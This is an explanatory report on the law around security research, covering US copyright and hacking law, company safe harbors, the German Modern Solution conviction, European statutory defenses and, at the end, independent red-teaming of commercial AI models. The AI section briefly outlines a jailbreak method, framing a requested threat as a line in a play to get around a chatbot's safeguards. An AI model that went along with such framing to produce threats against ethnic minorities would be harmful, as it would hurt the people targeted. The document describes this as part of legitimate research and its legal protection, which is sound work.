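The 2015 rule's one-year delay gave time to prepare to agencies that oversee areas such as medical devices and vehicle safety. The rule's list of devices also left out much equipment whose failure could hurt people. A researcher could test a spare pacemaker but not a hospital infusion pump, which is neither an implant nor a consumer product. After 2018, she could test a pump she had bought, or one in a hospital that gave her permission.

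Until October 2021, the copyright exemption covered security research only if it broke no other law. Before the *Van Buren* ruling, a vendor could argue in some courts that a researcher who had broken its terms had violated the CFAA and therefore also lost the exemption. Breaking another law no longer automatically disqualifies a researcher, although she can still be sued or prosecuted under that law.

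The exemption still covers only good-faith research, a term whose definition the Justice Department borrowed for its 2022 charging policy. No court has interpreted the word "solely" in the exemption, so its meaning is as unclear here as in the policy. A researcher has a good argument that a device she bought secondhand was "lawfully acquired", but it is less clear whether borrowing one counts as acquiring it. For a borrowed device, Park and Albert suggest asking whether the owner acquired it lawfully.

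In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to add an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The existing security exemption will probably continue, because the office announced on October 28, 2026 that it plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewals would last from October 2027 to October 2030, but the Librarian of Congress still has to approve them.

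*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) explains why the office did not renew the exemption for medical devices. The device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, submitted sworn statements from executives, and the office decided that the new evidence might make its earlier record unreliable. People who repair medical devices must now argue their case again, with comments due through March 2027. If vendors produced similar evidence against security research in a later round, researchers might have to do the same.

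### Sharing tools

The Librarian can exempt circumvention but cannot lift the ban on supplying tools for it. The router's owner may therefore be allowed to write a program that decrypts its software, but giving the program to another researcher could still be illegal. The other researcher would have to write her own, even if both qualify for the exemption.

Ordinary tools such as screwdrivers and general-purpose debuggers are unlikely to cause legal trouble because they have many uses. Park and Albert consider specialized testing tools riskier and mention Metasploit, the framework that export rules exempt because anyone can download it. Public availability does not protect a tool under section 1201, which covers free tools as well as those sold. The permanent exemption for security testing allows some tools, but nobody has tested in court whether it covers Metasploit.

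Apple sued Corellium under this part of the law. Corellium's software imitates iPhones so that researchers can test Apple's operating system without a physical phone. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that much of Corellium's copying was fair use. But the companies settled before the courts resolved Apple's claim that Corellium supplied circumvention tools, so makers of similar tools cannot know whether they would win such a case.

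### A published promise, clause by clause

The copyright exemption does not protect a researcher from the CFAA, and it covers someone else's server only if the owner or operator has given permission. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues note that a company's permission greatly strengthens a researcher's legal position, but that few researchers seem to ask for it. A refusal could leave them worse off than if they had never asked. A vulnerability disclosure policy solves this problem by stating in advance what anyone may test and how to report flaws. Many policies also contain a safe harbor for research that follows the rules.

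GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, added an unusually detailed safe harbor to its bug bounty program in 2019. In the first clause, which covers the CFAA, GitHub says it considers research that follows the policy to be authorized, and it promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations. The authorization is more valuable than the promise. GitHub cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, but it can decide who may use its computers, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a researcher lacked authorization if GitHub had given it. A researcher who breaks the policy by mistake has only GitHub's promise not to act against her.

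GitHub also waives any claim under section 1201 for bypassing the locks on applications covered by the program. The waiver works well for software GitHub wrote itself. But a company's product may include a supplier's code, and only the supplier can waive its own copyright claims.

In another clause, GitHub waives conflicting restrictions in its other policies, including its terms of service, but only for research that the program allows. Without this clause, a researcher could follow the disclosure policy exactly and still breach the contract she accepted when she opened her account. The clause addresses a common worry, since Park and Thomas's interviewees mentioned contract law more often than any other risk.

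The scope section lists the products and sites people may test. GitHub does not authorize research on other companies' systems, and it tells researchers to ask first if they are unsure. It also reserves the right to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. A researcher who disagrees would have to persuade a court that GitHub had broken its promise, even though she had hoped to avoid a legal dispute.

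If another company sues, GitHub will not defend the researcher or pay her costs, but it does try to make a suit less likely. When a report affects another company's service, GitHub will not reveal the researcher's identity without her written permission. It also promises to share nothing else from the report until that company commits in writing not to take legal action. This protects a researcher who reports through GitHub, unless the other company has already identified her from its own logs.

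### Model language and the federal directive

Most companies do not need to write these clauses themselves, because disclose.io, which also runs the archive of threats against researchers, publishes a template. It covers hacking laws, circumvention and terms of service much as GitHub's policy does. If a third party sues a researcher who followed the rules, the company promises to make it known that she complied. Such a statement could support her claim to good faith, but it does not prove that the third party permitted tests on its own computers.

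Small differences in wording can affect whether a researcher is protected. The disclose.io template covers "accidental, good-faith" violations, while GitHub's policy covers "accidental or good faith" ones. If the electricity company had adopted the template, its customer would probably have been safe when she saw the first stranger's bill. But the template tells researchers to stop and report as soon as they come across personal data, and she opened two more bills on purpose. Her violation was then in good faith but not accidental, so GitHub's wording would give her a better chance of protection.

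In 2022 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, introduced its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a standard statement that customers can add to their programs. A researcher who knows the text does not have to study a new one for each company that uses it. Its definition of good-faith research is nearly the same as the Justice Department's. The statement covers research done while a program is active, so researchers who rely on it have reason to keep dated copies of the policy and scope.

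The US government requires its civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. In September 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which gave agencies 180 days to do so. Agencies had to list at least one system that people could test, treat research done in a good-faith effort to follow the policy as authorized, and promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over it. They then had to expand the policy's scope until it covered all their internet-accessible systems after two years.

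The directive gives researchers more freedom than many companies do. Agencies may not limit testing to US citizens or approved testers, and may not demand a researcher's name. They may ask her to wait a reasonable, limited time before publishing, but may not otherwise restrict what she tells others. An agency still decides whether she acted in good faith. The directive does not apply to state governments, the military or private companies, so it would not have protected Josh Renaud, the reporter who found teachers' data on a Missouri state website.

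### When the promise runs out

The drone maker DJI announced a bug bounty in 2017 before publishing its full terms. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, asked whether the company's servers were in scope, and DJI said they were. He found that DJI's developers had left access keys on public web pages, exposing customers' flight records and identity documents. DJI offered him $30,000, but the agreement it sent would have restricted what he could say, and in another letter the company raised the possibility of a CFAA claim. Finisterre turned down the money and published his account. DJI said its terms were meant to protect confidential data and allow time for repairs. Those aims are sensible, but Finisterre learned the terms only after he had done the work.

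A researcher can also lose the right to publish by accepting a reward. In 2019, Jonathan Leitschuh found that a website could make a Mac join a Zoom video call with its camera on. He refused Zoom's bounty because the terms would have forbidden him to disclose the flaw even after the company fixed it. He waited 90 days, then published. Zoom at first defended the hidden web server that made the flaw possible, but announced the next day that it would remove the server. If he had taken the money, Zoom might have kept the server, and its customers would not have known to object.

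Companies have good reasons for some limits on publication. A short delay gives a vendor time to fix a flaw and check whether its other products have it too, and limits can protect other people's data that a report may contain. These reasons do not justify silence after customers have had time to update, when secrecy mostly protects the vendor's reputation.

Limits on scope are easier to defend. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider cannot give strangers permission to attack the provider's other customers, and a test that crashes a hospital system could hurt patients. A company may also have duties under privacy law when an outsider sees customers' records, even if the company trusts that person. But a company can use scope to keep people away from its worst code. If it leaves an old billing system out of scope because it knows the system is full of security flaws, it will keep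 honest researchers away without stopping criminals.

Companies also have reason to insist that people follow the rules before they start. In 2016, two hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign confidentiality agreements. A jury later convicted its security chief, Joe Sullivan, of helping to conceal the breach. He argued on appeal that the agreements had retroactively authorized the hackers' access, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2025. The ruling makes it harder to disguise extortion as research. It also means that if the electricity company had no policy when its customer changed the account number, it could decide not to sue her but could not retroactively authorize her access.

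## The Modern Solution conviction and statutory defenses in Europe

A safe harbor in a company's policy protects only people who test that company's systems. A statutory defense is a safe harbor written into law, so an accused person can rely on it in court even if the company wants a conviction. Portugal and Belgium have adopted such protections, and the British government has promised one. Germany has none, and in January 2024 a German court fined a freelance programmer 3,000 euros for opening a database with a password he had found in his customer's software. He challenged the conviction in higher courts, and all of them let it stand.

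### One password for every shop

Modern Solution, a company in Gladbeck, Germany, sold a program that let small online shops offer their goods on large marketplaces such as Otto, Kaufland and Check24. The company kept the details of all the shops' customers in a single database on its own servers. The program used the same database password for every shop, and Modern Solution had left it unencrypted in the program file, which anyone could download at the time. Scherschel reports in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* that this exposed the names, addresses and account details of around 700,000 shoppers. He covered the case for heise online, a German technology site that had confirmed in 2021 that the data were accessible.

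One of Modern Solution's customers had hired the programmer to find the cause of a problem with the software. He had already seen the program connect to a database. He later testified that he opened the program file in an ordinary text editor and saw the password next to other connection details he recognized. He logged in, found records of other shops' customers, took screenshots and told Modern Solution.

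By Scherschel's account, the company was uncooperative, so the programmer took the story to a blogger who wrote about online retail. Modern Solution then closed the hole and reported both men to the police. The authorities dropped the case against the blogger. In October 2021, police searched the programmer's home and confiscated all his work equipment.

In a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *German IT Consultant Fined Thousands for Reporting Security Failing*, Modern Solution said it did not know how far the "ethical hacker" had passed on or used the data. It also told the police that he wanted to harm the company because he was working on a competing product, according to Scherschel's *Modern Solution*. A company that hears about a breach from someone it believes to be a rival, and does not know what he has done with the data, may reasonably want an investigation. But when the police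 arrived in October, the company had known for about three months who he was and what he had found.

### Whether a readable password secures anything

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to gain unauthorized access to data under three conditions. The data must not be intended for the person who accesses them, they must be "specially secured" against unauthorized access, and the person must overcome that security. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. When parliament created the offense in 1986, it meant to exclude people who got into a system without retrieving data. Since a 2007 amendment, gaining access has been enough.

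The American CFAA has no requirement that data be specially secured, so the programmer had an argument that the electricity customer who changed an account number would not have. It persuaded only the first court:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Jülich District Court | Refused to hold a trial because the data had no effective protection |
| July 2023 | Aachen Regional Court | Ordered a trial because a password is enough protection |
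| January 2024 | Jülich District Court | Convicted the programmer and fined him 3,000 euros |
| November 2024 | Aachen Regional Court | Dismissed his appeal |
| July 2025 | Cologne Higher Regional Court | Found no legal error, which made the conviction final |
| September 2025 | Federal Constitutional Court | Declined to hear his complaint and gave no reasons |

When the Aachen court ordered the trial, it gave a second reason besides the password. It said the programmer could have obtained the data only by decompiling the software, which means translating a finished program back into something close to its source code. Decompiling takes some skill, so on that view he had overcome a real obstacle.

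Prosecutors spent much of the trial trying to prove that the defendant had decompiled the program. Police had found traces of decompiling on his computers, but the traces dated from after he had accessed the data. The court did not examine the program file or test his claim that he had needed only a text editor. The judge convicted him anyway, reasoning that parliament had meant to criminalize "hacking as such" and that it was enough that the protection was "not easy for everyone" to get around. On appeal, the Aachen court considered it irrelevant how he had obtained the password. It was enough that the password was neither easy to guess nor publicly known.

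German legal authorities disagree about how much protection the law requires. In *Die Strafbarkeit des „Hackings“* (2024), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) calls passwords a standard example of special security, but explains that overcoming a safeguard should take considerable time or technical effort, so that trivial cases stay outside the criminal law. Hilgendorf, who advised parliament on the 2007 amendment, likewise wrote that a safeguard should not count if anybody could easily overcome it. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) cite a 2020 Federal Court of Justice ruling for the opposite view, that the existence of a safeguard matters, not how hard it is to defeat. They criticize that approach in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, their white paper for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society.

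The courts' reasoning is weakest on this point. A password that anyone can download and read in a text editor is close to publicly known, and the Aachen court treated public knowledge as a reason not to convict. The court could have answered that most people would not think to look for a password in a program file. But it would then have had to decide how much skill the search took, and nobody in the courtroom had tried the search.

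The courts had a stronger basis for finding that the data were not intended for the programmer. His lawyers argued that Modern Solution had supplied the software, and everything in it, to his customer. The customer's own program used that password whenever it connected, so he could plausibly believe that he was allowed to use it too. But according to the research service's paper, knowing a password does not in itself give someone a right to the data behind it. Modern Solution had never intended one shop to read the records of another shop's customers, and the programmer knew what the records were once they appeared on his screen.

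On appeal, the Aachen court said that he would have avoided liability if he had ended the access as soon as he saw those records. His undisputed screenshots proved that he had continued. This gives researchers a rule of sorts, but following it may leave them without evidence, and a company can easily ignore a report that has none. Modern Solution was slow to act even on a report from someone who had evidence. The rule is also hard to find in the statute. Petersen and colleagues point out that the offense is complete once a person gains the ability to access data, even if they never do so.

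One prosecutor also treated the decompiling software on the programmer's computer as a sign of dishonest intent, though programmers use such tools every day to find faults. Section 202c of the Criminal Code punishes people who make or obtain programs whose purpose is to commit data offenses, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2009 (2 BvR 2233/07) that a program's suitability for crime is not enough.

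The programmer's constitutional complaint argued that his trial had been unfair and that the conviction restricted his freedom to practice his profession. His lawyer had hoped that the court would explain how to apply section 202a even if it rejected the complaint. Three judges unanimously turned it down on September 15, 2025, without giving reasons. Scherschel's *Comment* on the Aachen appeal ruling conceded that the ruling might be in line with established law but called it a disaster for IT security. Some researchers told heise online that they would no longer report a flaw in a similar situation. They may change their minds when they find one, but the case gives them good reason to hesitate. The fine was small, but the programmer also had to pay the costs of the proceedings, which lasted four years.

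### Does Germany protect researchers?

The CyberUp Campaign, a British group that wants to reform the Computer Misuse Act, lists Germany among eight places that already give security professionals legal protection. The others are Australia, Belgium, France, Hong Kong, Malta, Portugal and the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). The list is too generous because in the United States, for example, the protection from prosecution under the CFAA is only a charging policy that a defendant cannot invoke in court.

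German law protects researchers even less. Someone hired by a company to look for flaws commits no offense, because the company's consent makes the access authorized. But the research service's 2024 paper found no exception for people who test a system on their own initiative, either in section 202a or in section 202b, which covers the interception of data in transit.

One legal scholar had suggested that such researchers could claim necessity, a general defense for people who break the law to avert a danger. The paper rejects this for three reasons:

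- A flaw that nobody has found yet is not a present danger in the sense the defense requires.
- Finding the flaw does not remove the danger, because only the operator can repair it.
- A researcher could ask for the operator's consent first, which would intrude less on the operator's rights.

The third reason holds only if operators answer requests. Many did not in the 2017 study by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, and Petersen and colleagues cite an independent researcher in the EU who got replies to only 15 percent of similar requests. The first reason also applies poorly to the Modern Solution case, because the company's database was already exposing people's data when the programmer found it. But he could not know that until he had logged in, and by then he had met most of the elements of the offense.

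CyberUp may have been thinking of a draft that Germany's justice ministry published in November 2024. Under that draft, access would not have counted as unauthorized if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office, and the access was necessary to find the flaw. The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and the draft lapsed with it. In *Zeit zu handeln*, a statement of August 25, 2026, the Gesellschaft für Informatik said that the parties that formed the next government had promised legal certainty for security research in their coalition agreement, and called on them to begin the reform.

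Its white paper followed three workshops in May and June 2026 with security researchers, the car industry and digital-rights groups. Petersen and colleagues propose making intent to cause harm an element of the offenses in sections 202a and 202b. Anyone who reports a flaw now may be confessing to a crime, because the report shows that they had access. Under the proposal, prosecutors would have to prove intent to harm, and a judge could throw out a weak case before trial. Modern Solution's claim about a competing product would then have become the central issue, and prosecutors would have needed evidence for it.

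The element proposed by Petersen and colleagues would protect people other than researchers. Someone who reads a neighbor's medical records out of curiosity may intend no harm, but German law should still be able to punish them. The November 2024 draft avoided this problem by requiring an intent to report. Petersen and colleagues regard a report to the manufacturer as a sign of good intentions, but their element would also protect people who never report anything.

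Their other demands cover problems that the draft did not address. They want the law to define "specially secured" with realistic criteria, and they want expert witnesses to explain to courts what adequate security looks like. They would let researchers decompile software to look for flaws. Copyright law now allows decompiling mainly to make programs work together. They would also amend or abolish section 202c. They oppose a register of approved hackers because someone who found a flaw by accident would have to wait for registration before reporting it, and criminals could sign up to look respectable.

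### A bounty request with a deadline

CyberUp's list also includes Malta. In October 2022, students there emailed FreeHour, a timetable-sharing app for students, about a flaw that exposed its users' private data. They asked for a bug bounty and gave the company three months to fix the flaw before they would publish it. The company saw the request for money combined with a deadline as a threat and went to the authorities. Police arrested the students and seized their computers.

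The students' message asked about a reward and set a deadline, both of which are ordinary in security research. Many companies pay bounties, and Petersen and colleagues give 45 to 90 days as the usual international period for fixing a software flaw. But someone who has never dealt with a researcher may know this combination only from blackmail, where the sender also names a sum and a date. The students could have lowered the risk of being misread by reporting the flaw first and asking about a reward after FreeHour had fixed it. FreeHour could have checked for extortion by asking what would happen if it paid nothing, since an extortionist would have had to repeat the threat, while a researcher would have explained that the deadline applied either way.

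The case ended with a presidential pardon, which helps the people it names but does not settle whether other students can legally test an app. The pardon also came after the arrests, the part of the case most likely to frighten other students.

### Portugal's conditions

Portugal changed its law through Decree-Law 125/2025 of December 4, 2025, which mainly carries out the European Union's NIS2 directive on network security. The decree added an article on acts that are not punishable because they serve the public interest in cybersecurity. A researcher who has no permission from the owner of a system escapes punishment if she meets all of these conditions:

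- **Purpose.** She acts only to find vulnerabilities that she did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them.
- **Money.** She seeks no financial gain beyond her normal professional pay.
- **Reporting.** She immediately reports what she finds to the system's owner and to the national cybersecurity center, and to whoever is responsible for any personal data involved.
- **Restraint.** She does only what is necessary to find the flaw. She does not disrupt the service, and she does not damage, change or delete data.
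- **Methods.** She does not use denial-of-service attacks, malware, phishing or other deception, or stolen passwords.
- **Personal data.** She does not process personal data in violation of data protection law.
- **Deletion.** She keeps any data she obtained confidential and deletes them within 10 days after the owner has fixed the flaw.

These rules are more useful than a general promise to spare people who act in good faith, because a researcher can check most of them before she starts. The electricity customer would probably have met them if she had also written to the national center, although a prosecutor could ask whether she still needed to view the third stranger's bill. The FreeHour students could have lost protection under the condition on money because they asked for a bounty, even though they had found a real flaw and reported it to the company that could fix it.

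The condition on money guards against people who find flaws and demand payment to keep them secret, but it also affects researchers who earn part of their income from bounties. A company that announces a bounty program usually authorizes the testing, so participants do not need the exemption. The risk falls on people who test a system uninvited and mention a reward afterwards.

### Reporting to the state in Belgium and France

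Belgium's legal protection for researchers depends heavily on reporting to the authorities. Petersen and colleagues summarize the conditions in article 23 of its cybersecurity law: the researcher must report promptly to the national cybersecurity center, intend no harm, and do only what is necessary and proportionate. Belgian law requires a first notice within 24 hours of discovery and a full one within 72 hours. The researcher may not publish the flaw without the center's agreement.

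Early notice to a public body gives a researcher dated evidence of good faith that the company cannot dispute. Someone outside the company also knows about the flaw and can press for a fix. But a person who finds a flaw by accident and phones only the company may lose the protection without knowing it existed. The limit on publication also gives the center the final say over when customers learn about a flaw, whereas Etcovitch and van der Merwe's American proposal would let a researcher publish after an agreed period.

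France offers much less protection, despite its place on CyberUp's list. Under a 2016 law, officials at the national cybersecurity agency do not have to tell prosecutors about a report from someone who acts in good faith and reports only to the agency. The agency keeps that person's identity confidential. The German research service concludes that a French court may then acquit the researcher or give a lighter sentence, but the researcher has no right to be acquitted. French courts had earlier convicted a journalist who told Microsoft about a flaw and then published information that could be used to exploit it. They rejected his argument that he wanted to warn the public.

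Poland has the simplest rule of the countries Petersen and colleagues recommend as models, which they consider the most liberal approach. It exempts people who act solely to secure a system. This is easier to follow than Portugal's list, but it gives a Polish researcher no set of steps to point to when she has to persuade a court of her purpose.

### The programmer under Portuguese law

The German programmer would have met some of Portugal's conditions easily. He did not crash the database or install anything, and nobody claimed that he had altered the records. His customer was paying him for ordinary professional work, which the condition on money allows, although he would have had to answer Modern Solution's claim that he was a competitor.

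His main difficulty in Portugal would have been the purpose condition, since the exemption covers people who act only to find vulnerabilities. He always insisted that he had opened the database to find the bug that was troubling his customer. This was his best argument in Germany, because it explained why he thought the data were meant for him, but in Portugal it could have counted against him. A judge could find that his purpose changed when he recognized the flaw and that everything he did afterwards was aimed at getting it fixed, but his first login would still fall outside the exemption. The lapsed German draft also required an intent to find a security flaw, so both rules suit people who look for flaws better than those who come across them while doing something else.

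He might also have broken the condition on methods. Modern Solution had put the password in a file on his customer's computer, so he did not steal it in the everyday sense. A prosecutor could still argue that the ban on stolen credentials is meant to prevent people from using a login to get other shops' data. In his defense, he could reply that the ban is aimed at people who trick or rob a user, and that the shared password was the vulnerability. He could hardly have confirmed the flaw without trying the password.

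The programmer told Modern Solution about the flaw, but Scherschel's articles mention no report to a public authority. In Portugal, he would have had to inform the national center as well. The center might have helped him more than the blogger did, since it could have put pressure on the company without publicity. The Portuguese decree requires data to be kept confidential, so under it he could probably have described the flaw to a journalist but not shared the screenshots.

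Under the deletion rule, he would have had 10 days to delete his screenshots once Modern Solution had closed the hole in the summer of 2021, and that deadline would have passed well before the police searched his home in October. To meet this condition, he would have had to destroy his best record of how little he had looked at. A careful researcher could keep dated notes of each step without including personal data, but few people who find a flaw while fixing a bug will think of this.

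The Modern Solution defendant would have had a better chance in Portugal than in Germany, where the courts had no exemption to apply, but he could still have lost. Portugal's exemption is only a year old, so nobody knows how strictly judges there will read its conditions.

### Britain's promised defense

Parliament passed Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, after a hacking incident involving the late Duke of Edinburgh. Under section 1, a person commits the basic offense by making a computer perform any function with the intention of accessing a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The offense does not require damage or a bad motive, and it carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

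British law also does not require the person to overcome any security, so the German programmer could not have relied on the weakness of the password. He would have had to argue that he did not know his access was unauthorised. When he first logged in with a password from his customer's software, he may have thought he was allowed to. Once he saw other shops' customers, any further request to the database would have been hard to defend. A British court might therefore have drawn the line at about the same place as the court in Aachen.

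In Park and Thomas's interviews, British researchers described the Act as a legal risk, and some researchers have dealt with the police directly. Police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after someone mistakenly connected his research with WannaCry, the malware that disrupted hospitals and companies in 2017.

CyberUp proposes a defense that a person could raise in court after being charged. It rests on four principles:

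1. The benefits of the activity must outweigh the potential harm.
2. The person must take all reasonable steps to minimize the risks.
3. The person must act in good faith, with the intention of improving security.
4. The person must be competent to do the work, as shown for example by qualifications or experience.

The government resisted such proposals for years. In January 2025, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected one set of amendments because he thought criminals could use them as a loophole. CyberUp's test would require defendants to show that they had good intentions, that they had limited the risks, and that other people stood to benefit. This would make it harder for a thief to pose as a researcher than if good intentions alone were a defense.

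In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, committed the government to amending the Computer Misuse Act to protect security professionals. Members of the House of Lords tried to do this by amending the Crime and Policing Bill. Their amendments would have added a defense for vulnerability research and threat intelligence, according to *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* by Holmes, one of those members. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the government announced in the King's Speech on May 13, 2026, that it would include the reform in a new National Security Bill.

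The government said the bill would "unlock the power of cyber security professionals" but did not give the wording of a defense. It was more specific about new police powers, including an order to control the behavior of cybercriminals and a power to search people who may be hiding evidence for a suspect. CyberUp welcomed the announcement and said the test would be whether the law contained a clear and workable defense. It is uncertain how far the bill had progressed by December 2026, or whether its text contained a defense. The promise does not protect researchers until a defense is in force.

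The programmer would have had a good case under CyberUp's test. His access led Modern Solution to close a hole that exposed the data of around 700,000 people, and the known harm was limited to the records he looked at and the screenshots he took. Unlike the Portuguese rule, the test does not require him to have set out to find vulnerabilities, so his work for a customer would not have counted against him. He was also a professional who understood what he had found. He would have had the most difficulty showing that he took all reasonable steps to limit the risk, because he could have stopped at the first unfamiliar record and covered the names in his screenshots. He also went to a blogger, though he could have answered that the company had not fixed the hole after he reported it privately.

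Other people would have more trouble with the fourth principle. The electricity customer and most students have no security qualifications. If courts took competence to mean certificates, the defense would protect those who already have employers and lawyers and exclude many who find flaws by chance. A fairer court would ask whether a person had the skill for what she did, and changing one digit in a web address takes very little skill.

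A defense of this kind also comes late in a case. The programmer could have argued CyberUp's defense in court in Jülich in January 2024, but by then, unless police had returned the equipment they took, he had been without it for more than two years. Police would probably still have searched his home, because in October 2021 they had a complaint from a company that called him a rival, and they could not know whether he met the four principles until they investigated him.

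## Independent testing of AI models

People who test commercial AI models usually don't open other people's records, which is what got the German programmer and the electricity customer into trouble. Testers sign up for an account, type requests and study the answers. But the company that runs the model can close their accounts without going to court, and its terms may also allow it to sue them.

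Independent evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people whom its developer neither employs nor selects. Much of it is red teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully, as an adversary would, so that they can report the behavior.

### What a tester risks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will write threats against ethnic minorities, and whether it refuses less often for some groups than for others. To find out, she has to ask it for threats, so she sends several hundred requests. When the chatbot refuses, she tries jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around its safeguards, for example by presenting the threat as a line in a play. She publishes the refusal rates but not the threats.

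A researcher who jailbreaks an AI model to test it probably breaks her contract with the company that provides it. AI companies' usage policies list forbidden uses, and breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service. In early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Companies could close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and could also take legal action. Many of them praised outside research in their documents but did not explain when they exempted it from these rules. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about exemptions and got no answer.

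Losing an account can end more than one project, because a researcher may need the same account for all her other work on the model.

Hacking law is less of a threat to the researcher because she has a valid account and the company's server answered her requests. After *Van Buren*, asking for forbidden content through an account she is allowed to use probably does not violate the CFAA, though the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can put part of a system off limits. Her legal risk rises if the company bans her in writing and she opens a second account, because federal prosecutors treat access after a clear written ban as unauthorized.

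In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times*'s copyright infringement lawsuit against it, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model, done by prompting it, amounted to hacking. Because the newspaper was suing OpenAI, the allegation is weak evidence of how the company would treat a safety researcher, but it does show that a company may call someone else's prompting hacking when the results hurt it.

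### Security flaws and other harmful behavior

If one of the researcher's prompts had made the chatbot display another customer's conversation, she would have found an ordinary security flaw, and a standard vulnerability disclosure policy would probably cover her report. The threats are a different kind of problem, because the model wrote something that could hurt people without leaking any data or letting her bypass a login.

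Older safe harbors rarely cover this second kind of research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which supports legal protection for testers, points out that testers look for discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and fake intimate images. Fixing such flaws is not necessarily a "security" or "safety" activity, so a safe harbor limited to those activities may not apply.

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy limits good-faith research to work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. By late 2024, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the department was exploring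 protections for people who report AI flaws, but Cohen was still waiting for guidance in January 2026.

### Accounts closed during research

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney, an image-generator company, suspended the most. The team withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many researchers were affected or what they had been doing.

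In one public case, the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus investigated whether Midjourney's images plagiarized existing work. Midjourney banned Southen after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to infringe copyrights could face legal action or a permanent ban. Elsewhere in the terms, it told users that if their deliberate infringement cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

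Southen was later one of 23 co-authors on Longpre and colleagues' paper, so he was campaigning on the issue as well as giving evidence about it. The bans cost him money but did not stop the research.

The threat of account suspension reduced research on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. A team comparing jailbreaks on several chatbots left Ernie out of its main study and ran only a small experiment on it, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts and partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese. The team also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble.

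Longpre and colleagues also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They reported, based on informal conversations, that some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting, chose milder tests than they wanted, or shared their findings only with close contacts. They acknowledged that they had talked to people who did the research anyway, and so had missed those who gave it up.

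Much of the research was on Meta's Llama 2, because anyone could download the model and run it on their own computer, where no company could close an account over what a researcher typed. This is much like testing a router at home, and neither method works for a system that exists only on the developer's servers, such as a model that may have millions of users. Llama 2's license also ended a user's rights if model outputs became part of a lawsuit over intellectual property.

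### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises.

Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. The promise would deal with the CFAA, section 1201 and terms of service much as the disclose.io template does for security research. The protection would extend to tests of any model behavior the usage policy forbids, so it would cover the researcher who asked for threats.

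A company that promised not to sue a researcher could still close her account, so Longpre and colleagues also proposed a technical safe harbor. Under it, companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research just because the results might be against their interests. They would also offer a research access program with independent review, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore accounts closed by mistake.

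In return, researchers would have to test only systems the company had placed in scope, report flaws promptly, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also have to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The 90-day waiting period comes from ordinary software, where a vendor can write and release a patch. Bias in a model may have no single cause to fix, and the people it affects may want to know about it sooner. A waiting period makes more sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy than for statistics on refusal rates.

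### Who judges good faith

Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that companies not have "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that power in 2024. It lets a company decide that a researcher whose paper embarrassed it acted in bad faith, and the researcher can't appeal to anyone else.

Under the proposal, the answer would depend on what the researcher did, and she might have to justify it in court. That is fairer than leaving it to the company, but it is slow. For suspensions, Longpre and colleagues sketched a faster process:

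1. The researcher registers before she starts. She gives her name, her institution, the API key that identifies her account, her topic, the forbidden content she expects to request and her timetable.
2. If the company's monitoring flags her account, staff look for her registration. If there is none, they may suspend the account.
3. If she did register, staff check whether a recognized institution stands behind her, whether her requests match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
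4. If they are still worried, they may suspend the account, but they must explain why to her institution or supervisor.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

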